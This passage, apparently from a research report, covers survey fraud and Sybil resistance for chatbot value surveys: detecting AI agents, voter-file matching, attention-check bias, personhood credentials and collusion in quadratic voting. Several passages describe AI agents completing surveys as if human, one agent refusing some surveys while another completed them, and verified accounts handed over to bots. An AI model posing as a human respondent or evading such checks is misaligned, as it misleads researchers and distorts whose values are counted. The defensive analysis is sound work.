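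Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents are agents. At that setting, the new detector would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 48 people, so more than three quarters of the flagged responses would come from people. Some of those people would probably be conscientious respondents who answer every optional question. A developer could use a stricter setting that wrongly flags 1% of people, but the detector would then catch 15.5% of agents, or about eight.

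Xu and Malkin detected chatbot use mainly by recording when participants copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere. They also had two people judge the written answers. The raters trusted 11 participants whom the main tests had flagged and suspected 6 whom those tests had passed. The researchers had no independent record of who had used AI, so they could not tell which method was right.

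The researchers had more success asking about AI directly. When their survey requested answers from real people only, Anthropic's browser agent refused to complete it in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's completed seven of 30. Across all versions of the survey, Perplexity's agent reported using AI in 27 of its 28 completed surveys, and Anthropic's in 33 of 35. Such questions are easy to add and may stop someone who casually hands a survey to a commercial agent, but they would not stop an agent whose operator had told it to pass as human.

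### Why matching people to voter records made the data worse

Checking names against official records seems a stronger defence than looking for odd answers. Pew asked respondents for their name and home address, then looked for a person of the same age and sex in a commercial voter file, which lists nearly all registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give these details, and 73% of those matched a record. The method counted everyone else as bogus.

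About four fifths of the 7,137 people removed had declined to give their details. They answered more honestly than those who agreed, with only 3% saying yes to ten or more of the 15 questions, compared with 12%. When Pew asked whether undocumented immigrants should be able to stay in the country legally, the order of the choices shifted the decliners' answers by 2 points, compared with 14 points among people who matched a record. A person who answers honestly has a reason to decline, because they would be giving a real address, whereas someone rushing to get paid may type whatever the survey asks for.

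Matching respondents to voter records then failed to separate honest people from bogus ones. The rate of implausible yes-saying was 12% both among everyone who gave their details and among those who matched. Mercer concludes that a fair number of bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not their own. Companies sell voter files, so a determined attacker could presumably copy identities from one.

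Matching also removes real people who are missing from the file, including many who are not registered to vote. A campaign pollster may not mind, but a developer gathering values for a chatbot usually wants to include non-voters and non-citizens. Treating a refusal as missing information instead of a failed check would do less damage, although impostors could then refuse too.

Better screening can make the overall result less accurate. Without any screening, Pew's respondents split evenly between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, although Trump had won by about two points. All three methods moved the sample further towards Harris. According to Mercer, genuine respondents leaned towards Harris while bogus ones tended to say they had voted for the winner, so the two errors had roughly cancelled out before screening. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, the people who said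 yes most often had claimed to vote for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points. Pew could check its results against a real election, but a developer asking how chatbots should behave has no such benchmark and cannot assume that a screened sample is closer to public opinion.

### A worker's record across studies

Ali's team admitted only workers with an approval rating above 95%, which reflects how often researchers have accepted their work. Kennedy and colleagues call such a requirement "dubious" for polls meant to represent people of all abilities, education levels and employment situations. Someone who reads slowly or has trouble with complicated instructions may have a lower rating, but a developer should still count their values.

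A worker's high approval rating shows mainly that earlier researchers were willing to pay for the worker's tasks. Xu and Malkin required a rating above 98%, and on Mechanical Turk they also required at least 100 approved tasks. They still suspected that 83.7% of the workers who took their standard survey on that platform had used AI. Researchers seldom reject such work, as Sehgal and colleagues also found when they examined payment records.

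Requiring a work record also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and it apparently does little to select more attentive workers. In the 2019 study *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, 78.6% of inexperienced workers passed all four attention checks, compared with 81.2% of a standard sample, though platforms have changed since then. The requirement does slow down an attacker who needs 50 accounts.

### Genuine members who fail the checks

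Checks often flag a larger share of some groups than of others. A group may include many impostors, its genuine members may find the check harder to pass, or both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 survey respondents claim to belong to a minority, and 60 of those 100 are genuine. A check catches 80% of the impostors. It also wrongly removes 15% of genuine members, perhaps because some read the survey in a second language, and 5% of everyone else.

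| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine members of the minority | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Impostors who claim to be members | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The check is correct for 938 of the 1,000 people, and the impostors' share of the minority falls from 40% to about 14%. But a genuine member is still three times as likely as anyone else to lose their place. If the nine who did were the least fluent, the developer has also lost the views of that part of the minority, and survey weights can restore the group's size but can't recover those views.

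The developer cannot see this table. All the developer sees is that the check removed 41 of the 100 people who claimed to be members. If s is the share of claimants who are impostors, t the share of impostors the check catches and w the share of genuine members it wrongly removes, then the share removed is

f = s × t + (1 − s) × w

Here the share of respondents removed is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.41. The share would be the same if 41% of respondents were impostors and the check made no mistakes, or if there were no impostors and the check wrongly removed 41% of the group's members. The developer needs evidence from outside the survey to tell these cases apart.

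Pew's trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic White respondents. If Hispanic people were more inclined to say yes, the same pattern should appear in samples that pollsters recruit at random. In a 2023 Pew study, 19% of Hispanic respondents in opt-in samples said yes to at least ten of 16 questions, compared with 1 to 2% in randomly recruited panels. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from people who falsely say they are Hispanic, as Mercer believes.

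Layout and placement can affect how many people pass checks that depend on reading instructions. In a YouGov experiment, respondents were told to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested" when asked about politics. Putting a line break between the instruction and the question lowered the pass rate by about seven points. The break mattered most on small screens, where people may have had to scroll to see the instruction. Younger, poorer and less educated people are more likely to answer on a phone, so even a minor layout choice can affect which groups remain in the sample. Placing the check early in the survey also lowered the pass rate by about seven points, although YouGov had expected people to do worse later, as they tired.

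Pass rates also differ between countries. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, 24% of participants who reached the second attention check failed it. Failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye, and much rarer in Britain, Romania and Uruguay. The paper describes the check as successful because it made data quality more even across countries. That is reasonable if the people who failed were careless, but if they failed because a translation was awkward or the format unfamiliar, the check removed people who would have given sincere answers.

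*Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* reports that, among 407 US college students, those who identified as Black were more likely to fail at least one attention check. Failure was not significantly linked to gender, age or Hispanic ethnicity. Excluding the 55 students who failed a check would have removed a disproportionate number of Black participants and made almost no difference to the consistency of answers on worry, stress, anxiety and depression.

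Attention checks are also poor measures of attention. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) discusses a survey with four of them, in which passing one was only modestly related to passing another. People sometimes pass by luck without paying attention, or fail because they misread a question. A rule that removes people for repeated failures can magnify small differences between groups. Suppose a developer gives 20 tests and removes anyone who fails two, much as Meta did with its annotators. Someone who mistakenly fails 3% of such tests has a 12% chance of removal. The chance rises to 34% for someone who mistakenly fails 6%, perhaps because the wording is less familiar to them.

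There is less evidence on disability and language, and it comes mainly from researchers' experience. Cho and colleagues warn that genuine participants from marginalised groups can behave in ways that researchers associate with fraud, and cite work with autistic people. *Flagged for Fraud* lists long pauses, vague replies and switched-off cameras among the behaviours of suspected impostors, but separates strong signs of fraud from behaviour that genuine participants also show. Someone answering in a second language might well pause, and an anxious person might keep the camera off. Cho and colleagues suggest asking people to turn the camera on briefly and then letting them turn it off.

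*Fraudulent Participation in Online Qualitative Studies* argues that tracking IP addresses or asking for proof of identity may discourage people from joining studies about drug use, sex work or migration status. Genuine participants deterred this way never reach the checks, so they will not appear in any count of wrongful removals. Whether or not people have a right to avoid identity checks, even a developer who cares only about accuracy should take their absence into account.

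### Deciding which checks to keep

Who gets flagged as a fraud may also depend on the screening system. *Assessing and Improving Data Integrity in Web-Based Surveys* compares a research team's own checks with those built into the survey software Qualtrics. The two often flagged different people, and the choice between them changed the distribution of key variables. Their results differed most for participants who took the parents' version of the survey, perhaps because impostors had guessed that the researchers wanted parents.

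Farash and colleagues tested how well each warning sign distinguished suspicious records from trusted ones. They treated records as trusted if their staff and volunteers had recruited the person face to face, at community events or through congregations, barber shops and beauty salons. They compared how often each sign appeared in the two groups and dropped the signs that distinguished them least. They also asked community members whether a sign might wrongly flag genuine people.

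This is a sensible method, but it can overrate some signs. One the team used was a survey completed between 1 and 4 a.m. Hardly anyone recruited at a community event would finish at that hour, so the sign would look very accurate. But a night-shift worker who found the survey online might trigger it. A better comparison would use trusted people who had also answered online, in their own time.

Developers can also report results with and without the people who failed attention checks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey of how people want AI regulated, used a demanding check that only about 61% of respondents passed. The results were substantially the same when the analysis included only the 8,631 who passed, though preferences were slightly more pronounced. If the two sets of results agree, the developer has little reason to remove anyone, and if they differ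 for a small group, the developer at least knows that the result depends on the screening.

### Recruitment by random invitation

Most of these checks matter less when people cannot sign themselves up. On a probability panel such as Pew's, which invites people by letter at random addresses, each member has one account and nobody can volunteer or nominate someone else. A 2020 study by Kennedy and colleagues found that 1% of interviews were bogus in each of two such panels, compared with 4 to 7% in four opt-in sources.

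Committing survey fraud for money is hardly worthwhile when a panel invites its members at random. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* from May 2026, Courtney Kennedy imagines someone running five AI accounts on opt-in sites. If each account took 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, that person would earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel take fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 for each, so someone using AI to answer for one of them would earn about $22 a month.

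It also protects against people who want influence. Suppose an advocacy group has 10,000 members willing to coordinate their answers, in a country of 260 million adults. All of them could try to join an opt-in panel. In a random sample of 1,000 adults, the expected number of members is

1,000 × 10,000 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.04

Fake accounts don't help an attacker when invitations go to postal addresses. The attacker would have to intercept letters or corrupt the company that sends them. However, an invited person can still ask a chatbot for answers or lie about their identity, and a dishonest research firm can invent data.

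Even a 1% rate of bogus respondents can distort results for a very small group. If half of the bogus respondents falsely claim to belong to a group that makes up 1% of the population, they will be about a third of its apparent members. This estimate assumes that they tick yes or no at random, which may be too pessimistic, but small groups need care even when people are invited at random.

The main drawback is cost, because researchers have to post letters, persuade reluctant people to take part and, in Pew's case, offer telephone interviews to those who will not answer online. Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in polls can give similar results when measuring what adults as a whole think. They do worse on young adults and on rare behaviours or traits, such as military service.

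Random invitation also works poorly for small groups because it finds so few of their members. A random sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population. With ten people, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question can be as large as 31 percentage points either way. To find 100 members, a developer would have to interview about 10,000 people and, at Pew's average of $11 each, spend $110,000 on payments alone. An opt-in panel can find 100 people who claim to belong to the group much more cheaply by searching its stored profiles, but more of them are likely to be impostors.

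A list of addresses also leaves out people without a fixed home. Developers can reach some of the missing groups through people those groups already trust, as Farash and colleagues did. About half of the records they kept came from face-to-face recruitment. Recruiting in person makes mass fraud difficult, but the sample depends on whom the recruiters know and where they go, so it cannot show what share of the group holds a given view.

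## Proving that one account is one person

Organisers of a survey that anyone can join can't rely on random invitations to keep out fake accounts, so they need another way to tell whether twenty accounts belong to twenty different people.

### Why accounts can't vouch for themselves

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about networks of computers that store copies of each other's files. Three copies are safer than one only if they are on three different computers. Douceur argued that, without a trusted authority, a computer that knows the others only through their messages can't be sure they are different computers, except under conditions that large networks don't meet.

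Suppose the network sets each newcomer a puzzle that a typical computer can only just solve in the time allowed. One computer posing as two newcomers should fail, because it has two puzzles to solve at once. But an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ newcomers. And if newcomers get their puzzles at different times, even a weak attacker can solve puzzles one after another and create accounts without limit.

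A long survey is a similar test and has the same flaws. Some people have far more time than others, and a survey that stays open for weeks lets one person complete it several times under different names. Cheap AI agents greatly widen the gap in resources.

Members could instead admit anyone for whom q existing members vouch. An attacker who gets q accounts into the network can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that a network without an authority is safe only if its members have nearly equal resources, they all check every newcomer at the same time, and the network requires more vouchers than it has dishonest members.

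Many systems implicitly depend on an authority. X requires a unique phone number from contributors to Community Notes, so it relies on phone companies not to hand out numbers too freely. Even when a system names its authority, that authority needs a way to make sure that each participant gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for this, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person.

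### Voting rules for when accounts are free

Organisers could choose a voting rule under which extra votes gain nothing, instead of checking accounts. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out every rule that treats all options alike and never rewards anyone for casting extra votes or for staying away. Each such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks one of them if every voter prefers it to the other. If voters disagree, it flips a coin between the two.

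Suppose 999 people prefer one wording of a principle and one person prefers another. Under any of these rules, the popular wording wins only half the time, so no developer would want to choose a chatbot's values this way. The dissenter has no reason to open more accounts, because extra votes wouldn't improve those odds.

Voting rules can work much better if extra votes cost something. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) found that the best rule for choosing between two options will then almost certainly pick the majority's choice if the electorate is large. But the probability is relatively low if the rule must also withstand groups whose members share the cost. An identity check that a determined person can get around may therefore still be useful if it makes a second account expensive, though it would be less useful against an organisation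 with a budget.

Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon took another approach in 2019, which was to make change harder than keeping things as they are. They wanted a rule under which Sybil accounts can't change the status quo against the will of the honest voters, while the honest voters still can. Let σ be the share of all votes that come from Sybil accounts. At worst, exactly half the honest voters support a proposal and every Sybil account does too, so its share of the vote is

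(1 − σ)/2 + σ = (1 + σ)/2

A rule that requires more than (1 + σ)/2 of the votes, where σ is the Sybil accounts' share, is safe. But if the Sybil accounts all vote against a proposal that every honest voter supports, the proposal gets only 1 − σ of the votes, so it passes only when σ is below one third. A later version of *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit.

In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020), Meir, Shapiro and colleagues get the same effect by adding fictitious votes for the status quo. If 100 of 1,000 votes come from Sybil accounts, adding 100 fictitious votes raises the threshold from more than 500 votes to more than 550. If all the Sybil accounts oppose a proposal, it then needs the support of about 61% of the 900 honest voters.

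Low turnout makes Sybil accounts more dangerous. In one of Meir and colleagues' examples, three honest people all prefer the status quo but only one of them votes, so two Sybil accounts win by two votes to one.

For a chatbot's constitution, the status quo would presumably be the developer's existing document. The rule would make it harder for outsiders to insert a principle but easier for them to keep one out, which was the attack in the Polis example. It would also give the extra votes to the developer's earlier choices. The developer would also have to guess σ, when measured rates of false participants vary widely between sources.

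### Four kinds of proof

Limiting the number of accounts per person avoids these compromises. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) says that an identity system's identifiers must be unique, meaning that no two people share one, and singular, meaning that no person has two. Ordinary usernames are unique, but making them singular is hard, and people have tried four main ways to do it.

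| Proof | Who issues it | What the issuer keeps | How it catches duplicates | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | A state, or a company that checks state documents | Document numbers already used | The number is already on the list | People without papers |
| Biometrics | Whoever runs the scanners | Templates made from irises, fingerprints or faces | A new scan resembles a stored one | People whose features don't scan well |
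| Vouching | Existing members | A map of who knows whom | Suspicious patterns in the map | People with few ties, or ties they need to hide |
| Simultaneous events | Local organisers | A list of random tokens | Nobody can be in two places at once | People who can't attend |

### Government documents

Suppose a company issues proofs based on passports. Many passports contain a chip with the holder's name, date of birth and photo, which the state has digitally signed. The company reads the chip, checks the signature and looks up the passport number in its list of used numbers. If the number is new, the company adds it to the list and issues a proof. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues explain in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that the company does not need to record which proof went with which passport.

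A photo of an identity card is much weaker evidence than a chip, because AI tools can produce a convincing picture of someone holding a false card. Ford (2020) points out in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that officials issue new documents on the basis of older ones, so a fraudster may need to deceive or bribe only one official in that chain to get a genuine document. One person can also have several genuine documents. Dual nationals legitimately hold two passports, and a system that counted passport numbers would count them twice.

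Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep proof based on documents. If a worldwide collection of values required such proof, it would miss people who are already hard to reach through online panels.

### Biometrics and World ID

World ID, which began as Worldcoin, is the best-known biometric system. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and the system checks that the same person hasn't enrolled before. The person can then use a phone app to prove, without giving a name, to other services that they are a distinct human.

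Worldcoin announced in July 2024 that it had reached 6 million sign-ups, which Adler and colleagues describe as the most of any such system. That was fewer than one in a thousand people worldwide. By then, regulators in several countries had investigated it, and some governments had restricted it on the grounds that its data collection broke local law, though they later lifted some of the restrictions.

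Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led the development of World ID. A rival AI developer that required World ID for a survey of values would depend on a competitor's project, and OpenAI could be accused of choosing its own respondents. Several of the personhood paper's authors also worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses the connection and says it does not endorse World ID.

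Biometric systems have to find duplicates without mistaking strangers for each other. If a scanner wrongly matches two people with probability f, and N people have enrolled, a newcomer will falsely match N × f of them on average. Ford applies this to Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which has more than a billion people enrolled. With a false-match rate of one in 100,000, a newcomer's iris would match about 10,000 strangers. Aadhaar therefore uses ten fingerprints and two irises, and flags a duplicate only when enough of them match. Ford thinks a fraudster could exploit this by enrolling again with one real fingerprint and mostly fake features, then using the real finger to pass later checks of that finger.

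The problem is smaller in a survey but doesn't disappear. A thousand people make 499,500 pairs, so the same error rate on a single iris would produce about five false matches, and the organizers might turn away five honest people.

Biometric checks can exclude people who have lost hands or eyes, or whose fingerprints have worn away from hard manual work. Accuracy can also differ between demographic groups, in which case the checks would exclude a larger share of some groups than of others. If someone steals the stored templates, the people affected can't change their irises as they would a password.

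### Vouching and social graphs

In a vouching system, founders admit a few people they know to be real, and those people vouch for others. Proof of Humanity works this way and had about 17,000 members in 2022. BrightID instead analyses the social graph, the map of who has connected with whom.

A friend can confirm that someone exists, but not that the person has no second account. Ford compares this to asking colleagues to certify that someone doesn't play the piano, when there is no piano at work. A person with several separate circles of friends could get a separate proof from each circle. Douceur's mathematics implies that if 1,000 honest members check newcomers at different times, and a newcomer needs only five of them to vouch, one attacker can show a different identity to each group of five and obtain 200 accounts.

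Programs that analyse social graphs look for a dense cluster of accounts with few links to everyone else, since an attacker can easily connect fake accounts to each other. Ford objects that a sensible attacker would link each fake account to a different set of real people instead. A genuine community with few outside ties can also look just like a cluster of fakes. A close-knit religious minority might well be such a community, and pluralistic alignment is supposed to include groups like that.

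The map of who is connected to whom is sensitive in itself. Someone who keeps a separate account for their life as a gay person may have good reason not to let any organisation see how the friends on that account connect to their other friends.

### Everyone in the room at once

Ford's preferred solution is the pseudonym party, which he first proposed with Jacob Strauss in 2008. People gather in an enclosed space before a deadline, and the organisers then close the entrances. Attendees leave one at a time, and an organiser scans a code on each person's phone. Nobody gives a name. The organisers publish the list of scanned codes, and anyone present can compare its length with the number of people they saw. Each code serves as proof of personhood until the next party, perhaps a few months later.

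The parties come close to meeting two of the conditions that Douceur considered unrealistic. Everyone has one body, so resources are equal, and everyone proves it at the same moment. This still works across many towns if they all close their doors at once, although time zones would put some parties in the middle of the night. Corrupt organisers could invent a party and fake the videos of it, so Ford suggests secretly choosing volunteers from other towns to attend as witnesses.

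Prisoners can't attend pseudonym parties, and neither can many people who are ill or at work. Ford suggests varying the times and making exceptions for people who can prove they were elsewhere. He concludes that pseudonym parties are the only plausible method that is inclusive, equal, secure and private. He is judging his own invention, but his criticisms of the alternatives are fair. The greater difficulty is persuading enough people to travel to an event so they can answer a survey about chatbots.

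### A personhood credential in one survey

A personhood credential can start from any of these proofs. Adler and colleagues define it by two requirements. First, the issuer gives each person at most one credential and takes steps against theft and transfer, such as making credentials expire. Second, the holder uses a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link those pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

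Suppose a developer asks the public to vote on principles for a chatbot. When one participant enrolled with an issuer some months earlier, her phone created a secret key k and a matching public key. The issuer checked that she had not enrolled before and added the public key to its list.

When she opens the survey, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that she holds a secret key matching one of the public keys on the list. The developer learns that an enrolled person has opened the survey, but not which one.

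Her phone also computes a number

t = H(k, s)

where s is the name of the survey and H is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The developer stores t with her votes. If she returns with a new email address, her phone has to produce the same t, and the survey rejects it. At another company's survey s is different, so she appears under an unrelated number.

If the developer gives each survey its own name s, it can't recognise anyone who takes part in more than one, so it couldn't invite people back as PRISM-X did or ban someone who cheated last time. Using one name for all its surveys would allow both, but the developer would then build up a record of each person's views. Paying participants could also reveal who they are, since a bank transfer usually includes the recipient's name.

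Some people will refuse to enrol. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials*, and many were wary of the unknown risks of a new technology. Their willingness to enrol depended partly on what data the issuer wanted and whether the issuer was a government or a company. Some thought credentials could protect opportunities for legitimate users of survey platforms. As with Pew's voter-file matching, people who decline may be more honest than those who agree.

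### Sold, borrowed and duplicated credentials

Credentials make a Sybil attack more expensive because the attacker has to find real people. The 71 false members in the Polis example would require 71 credentials. If holders lent theirs for a hypothetical $20 each, the attack would cost $1,420. That would deter someone who wants the survey payment, but not a company with money at stake. This case, in which a group shares the cost of extra votes, is also the one Wagman and Conitzer found hardest.

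Some systems pay members a regular income, which discourages them from selling their credentials outright. In September 2020, members of one such network, Idena, earned the equivalent of $50 to $60 a month, according to Siddarth and colleagues. But someone who lends a credential for one survey can keep the income. Adler and colleagues also warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots. Frequent repeat checks would help, but they would annoy everyone else.

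A credential holder may also act under pressure from an employer or a violent partner. Ford proposes giving each person at a pseudonym party a moment alone in a booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fake ones. Only the person knows which is real, so they can hand over a fake and vote secretly with the real one. Someone under constant watch could use the booth to pass their vote to a person they trust. The design was still unfinished when Ford described it, and it would not work for a credential that people obtain at home.

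Issuers can cheat as well. A developer can check that a credential is on the issuer's list, but not that it belongs to a real person, and the privacy protections make false credentials hard to trace. The developer therefore has to trust the issuer, much as clients of Op4G and Slice had to trust their supplier. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. Pseudonym parties allow at least a partial check, because attendees can count the people present.

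Adler and colleagues favour relying on several issuers because this gives people a choice and limits any one issuer's power. But someone who enrols with three issuers can vote three times. If 50 of 1,000 participants do this, they cast about 14% of the votes instead of 5%. The developer can reduce the problem by accepting issuers whose members don't overlap, such as states that enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check whether someone has already used it with another issuer. Any remaining duplicate accounts would particularly affect rules such as quadratic voting, which reward splitting votes between accounts.

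A credential also doesn't show who is answering. A person can verify an account and then let an AI agent complete the survey, and Adler and colleagues concede that a service could catch this only by watching for machine-like behaviour. In other settings, they want people to be able to authorise agents, for example to negotiate a sale. An agent that votes on values for its owner is more troubling, because the developer may end up collecting the model's values. The credential would still limit each person to one agent. Sehgal and colleagues measured ChatGPT use among workers who would presumably all have qualified for credentials, and the credentials would not have changed what those workers submitted.

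### A real person in the wrong group

Even a perfect personhood credential would show only that a participant is one person, not that they belong to the group they name. In the earlier example, about two thirds of a small group's apparent members were impostors, but each impostor was a distinct person and could have held a valid credential.

A credential stops one impostor from posing as several people. That would have helped the Australian researchers who found a few people posing as many families. Anyone attacking a small group would also have to recruit a separate person for each false member.

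But Sharpe Wessling and colleagues exposed impostors by comparing their old and new answers, and separate pseudonyms could prevent that comparison. If nobody can link a participant's answers to different surveys, the participant can claim to be Catholic in one and Muslim in the next. A panel could still compare answers across its own surveys by keeping one pseudonym per member, but it could not compare them with another panel's.

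### Proving one attribute

The same cryptography can also prove facts about the holder. An issuer that has seen someone's passport can sign a statement of their date of birth and nationality. The holder can later prove from it that they are over 18, or that they are Brazilian, without revealing anything else in the statement. The proof has to be tied to the same person's personhood credential, or people could use a friend's statement to claim a nationality they don't have.

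This would suit some of the collections described earlier. OpenAI could have confirmed nationality for its survey of people in 19 countries, though nationality doesn't establish where someone lives. A developer that balances its sample by age could confirm each participant's age band.

Each extra attribute makes a participant easier to identify. Suppose 5,000 people take part, one in 20 has a given nationality, and one in six falls in a given age band. If the two are unrelated, about 42 people share both. With a third unrelated trait that only 1% of people have, the expected number drops below one, so anyone who proves all three has probably identified themselves. People in small groups would lose their anonymity soonest. Ford makes a similar objection to systems that promise selective disclosure, because a service that needs strong proof will tend to ask for enough attributes to identify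 someone anyway.

Many identities have no issuer to sign the statement. States record births and citizenship, but many don't record religion or ethnicity, and few people have a document that states their sexual orientation. Aadhaar's operator says it deliberately stores no information on religion or caste. A new issuer for gay people would have to decide what counts as evidence and would learn who had applied. The cryptography could hide how members used their credentials, but not that they had enrolled. In a country that punishes homosexuality, even trying to set up such an issuer could endanger people.

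A religious body could certify its own members, but a church's register would include people who stopped believing decades ago and miss believers who never joined, so it matters who is allowed to certify membership. Culture is harder to certify, because a passport shows citizenship and not the traditions someone grew up with. Official records can also be wrong. If a trans woman's passport still says "male", a proof based on it would wrongly certify her as a man, even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

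## Collusion in quadratic voting

Even if every account belongs to a different person, those people can agree on how to vote. Such agreements are especially powerful under quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they care about an issue. Each participant gets a budget of credits, and casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten votes cost 100.

Suppose a developer gives each participant 100 credits to spend on proposed principles for a chatbot. Ninety people mildly oppose one principle and spend 4 credits each against it, which buys 180 votes in total. Twenty people care about it more than anything else on the list and spend all their credits in favour, which buys 200 votes, so the principle passes. Quadratic voting falls between one vote per person, under which the principle would have lost by 90 to 20, and one vote per credit, under which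 four of the supporters could have outvoted the ninety by 400 to 360.

Quadratic voting appeals to people who want to protect minorities, since a small group can win on the few issues it cares about most. Group-aware consensus also protects small groups, but it lets them block a principle even if they don't care much about it.

### Why votes cost the square

The main argument for the rule comes from Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. They consider a choice between two options in which people buy votes with money. Suppose getting their way is worth u dollars to a voter, and p is the chance that one more vote changes the result. An extra vote is then worth p × u. Someone who already has v votes pays about 2v for the next one, so they stop buying when

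2v = p × u, or v = (p/2) × u

If p is the same for everyone, each person's votes are proportional to how much they care, and the option with the greater total value wins even if fewer people want it. No other pricing rule has this property. If v votes cost v³, for example, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

In fact p differs between voters. When the population leans one way, a person with an extreme view on the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl prove that the chance that the electorate includes such a person falls in inverse proportion to its size, so in a large electorate the more valued option almost always wins. The proof assumes that people's values are independent, that everyone knows how values are spread across the population, and that each voter decides alone.

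A survey of values for a chatbot would break several of these assumptions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that the original proposal was for two options and real money. A developer would presumably hand out equal credits instead, so that rich people couldn't buy more influence. But credits have no use outside the survey, so someone who hardly cares about any of the issues will spend as many as someone who cares intensely about all of them. The votes then show which issues matter most to each person, but not how strongly one person cares compared with another.

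Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that real voters would behave as the theory requires. They think social and psychological forces would mostly determine how people vote, since few people could work out the chance that an extra vote matters. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015), Glen Weyl, who proposed the rule, estimates what happens if voters misjudge that chance to different degrees. For a large and evenly balanced electorate, the resulting inefficiency is

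1/2 − 1 / (2√(1 + σ²))

where σ measures how much the misjudgements vary. The scale runs from 0, when the more valued option always wins, to 1, when it always loses. If σ is 1, the formula gives about 0.15. One person, one vote scores about 0.10 if strength of feeling follows a normal curve, but about 0.43 in an example where a few people care enormously. Quadratic voting is therefore most useful when some people care far more than others, and it can do worse than ordinary voting when they don't.

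### Duplicate accounts and traded votes

If one person spends 100 credits on an issue, they get 10 votes. If they can split the same credits evenly among n identities, they get

n × √(100/n) = √(100n)

Splitting 100 credits evenly among four identities yields 20 votes, and splitting them among a hundred yields 100 votes, because an identity's first vote uses fewer credits than each later one.

In most surveys a new account would come with its own credits, so the gain is larger. With 100 credits each, n accounts can cast 10n votes on one issue. Ordinary voting also gives n accounts n times the influence of one, but quadratic voting lets the attacker concentrate that influence on a single issue. If honest participants spread their 100 credits evenly over 25 principles, each casts two votes per principle, while a false account can cast ten votes on one. Twenty false accounts then have as much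 influence on that principle as 100 honest participants.

Personhood credentials would prevent both attacks if each person could have only one, but they would not stop two real people from trading votes. Suppose Ana cares only about privacy and Ben cares only about how chatbots discuss religion. If each spends 100 credits on their own issue, each issue gets 10 votes. If they agree to each spend 50 credits on each issue, each person casts √50 (about 7.1) votes per issue, so both issues get about 14 votes from the same 200 credits.

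The gain grows with the number of traders. If k people with k different causes each divide their credits evenly among all the causes, every cause gets 10√k votes. Ten people can thus raise each of their causes from 10 votes to about 32. The formula is the same as for splitting credits among identities, because each trader in effect uses the others as extra accounts. People outside the trade lose influence, and the developer wrongly concludes that Ana cares about religion.

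A direct payment works in much the same way. Ana needs 19 credits for her tenth vote on privacy, while a friend who hasn't voted on it needs only 1 credit for a first vote. Anyone with strong views therefore has a reason to recruit people with weak ones. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that collusion is a bigger problem under this rule than under ordinary voting. Caring more makes people more likely to turn out and inform themselves in an ordinary election, and under quadratic voting it also affects how many votes they buy.

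Traders have a reason to cheat each other. If Ben secretly spends all his credits on religion while Ana keeps her promise, religion gets about 17 votes and privacy only 7. Their agreement therefore depends on trust or a way to prove how they voted.

### How many colluders it takes

Weyl also estimated how large a conspiracy would have to be to do serious damage. He modeled California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage as if people had bought votes with money. He assumed the worst case, in which the colluders are the people with the most extreme views on one side.

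If nobody else expects collusion and the colluders keep their promises, a group of three to seven people could be enough. If each member must also have no reason to break the agreement, the group would need nearly 100 people. If the public expects collusion, it would need about 1,000, because other voters would think a close result more likely and buy more votes. One person posing as many would need one or two dozen identities if nobody suspected it, and hundreds of thousands if people partly expected it.

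Weyl concludes that authorities would probably detect any conspiracy large enough to matter. He says that he did not fully prove any of his results, and he puts his confidence in the ones about collusion and fraud at 90% or more.

Weyl's more reassuring figures depend on conditions that a value survey lacks. Participants with a fixed budget can't buy more votes when they suspect a conspiracy, though they could move credits from other issues. They might vote only once and never learn that anyone was colluding. Surveys also have no authority that investigates vote trading, and they are much smaller than California's electorate. In Weyl's model, the number of identities an unsuspected fraudster needs grows with the sixth root of the population, so for 1,000 participants it would fall to between two and five.

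### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

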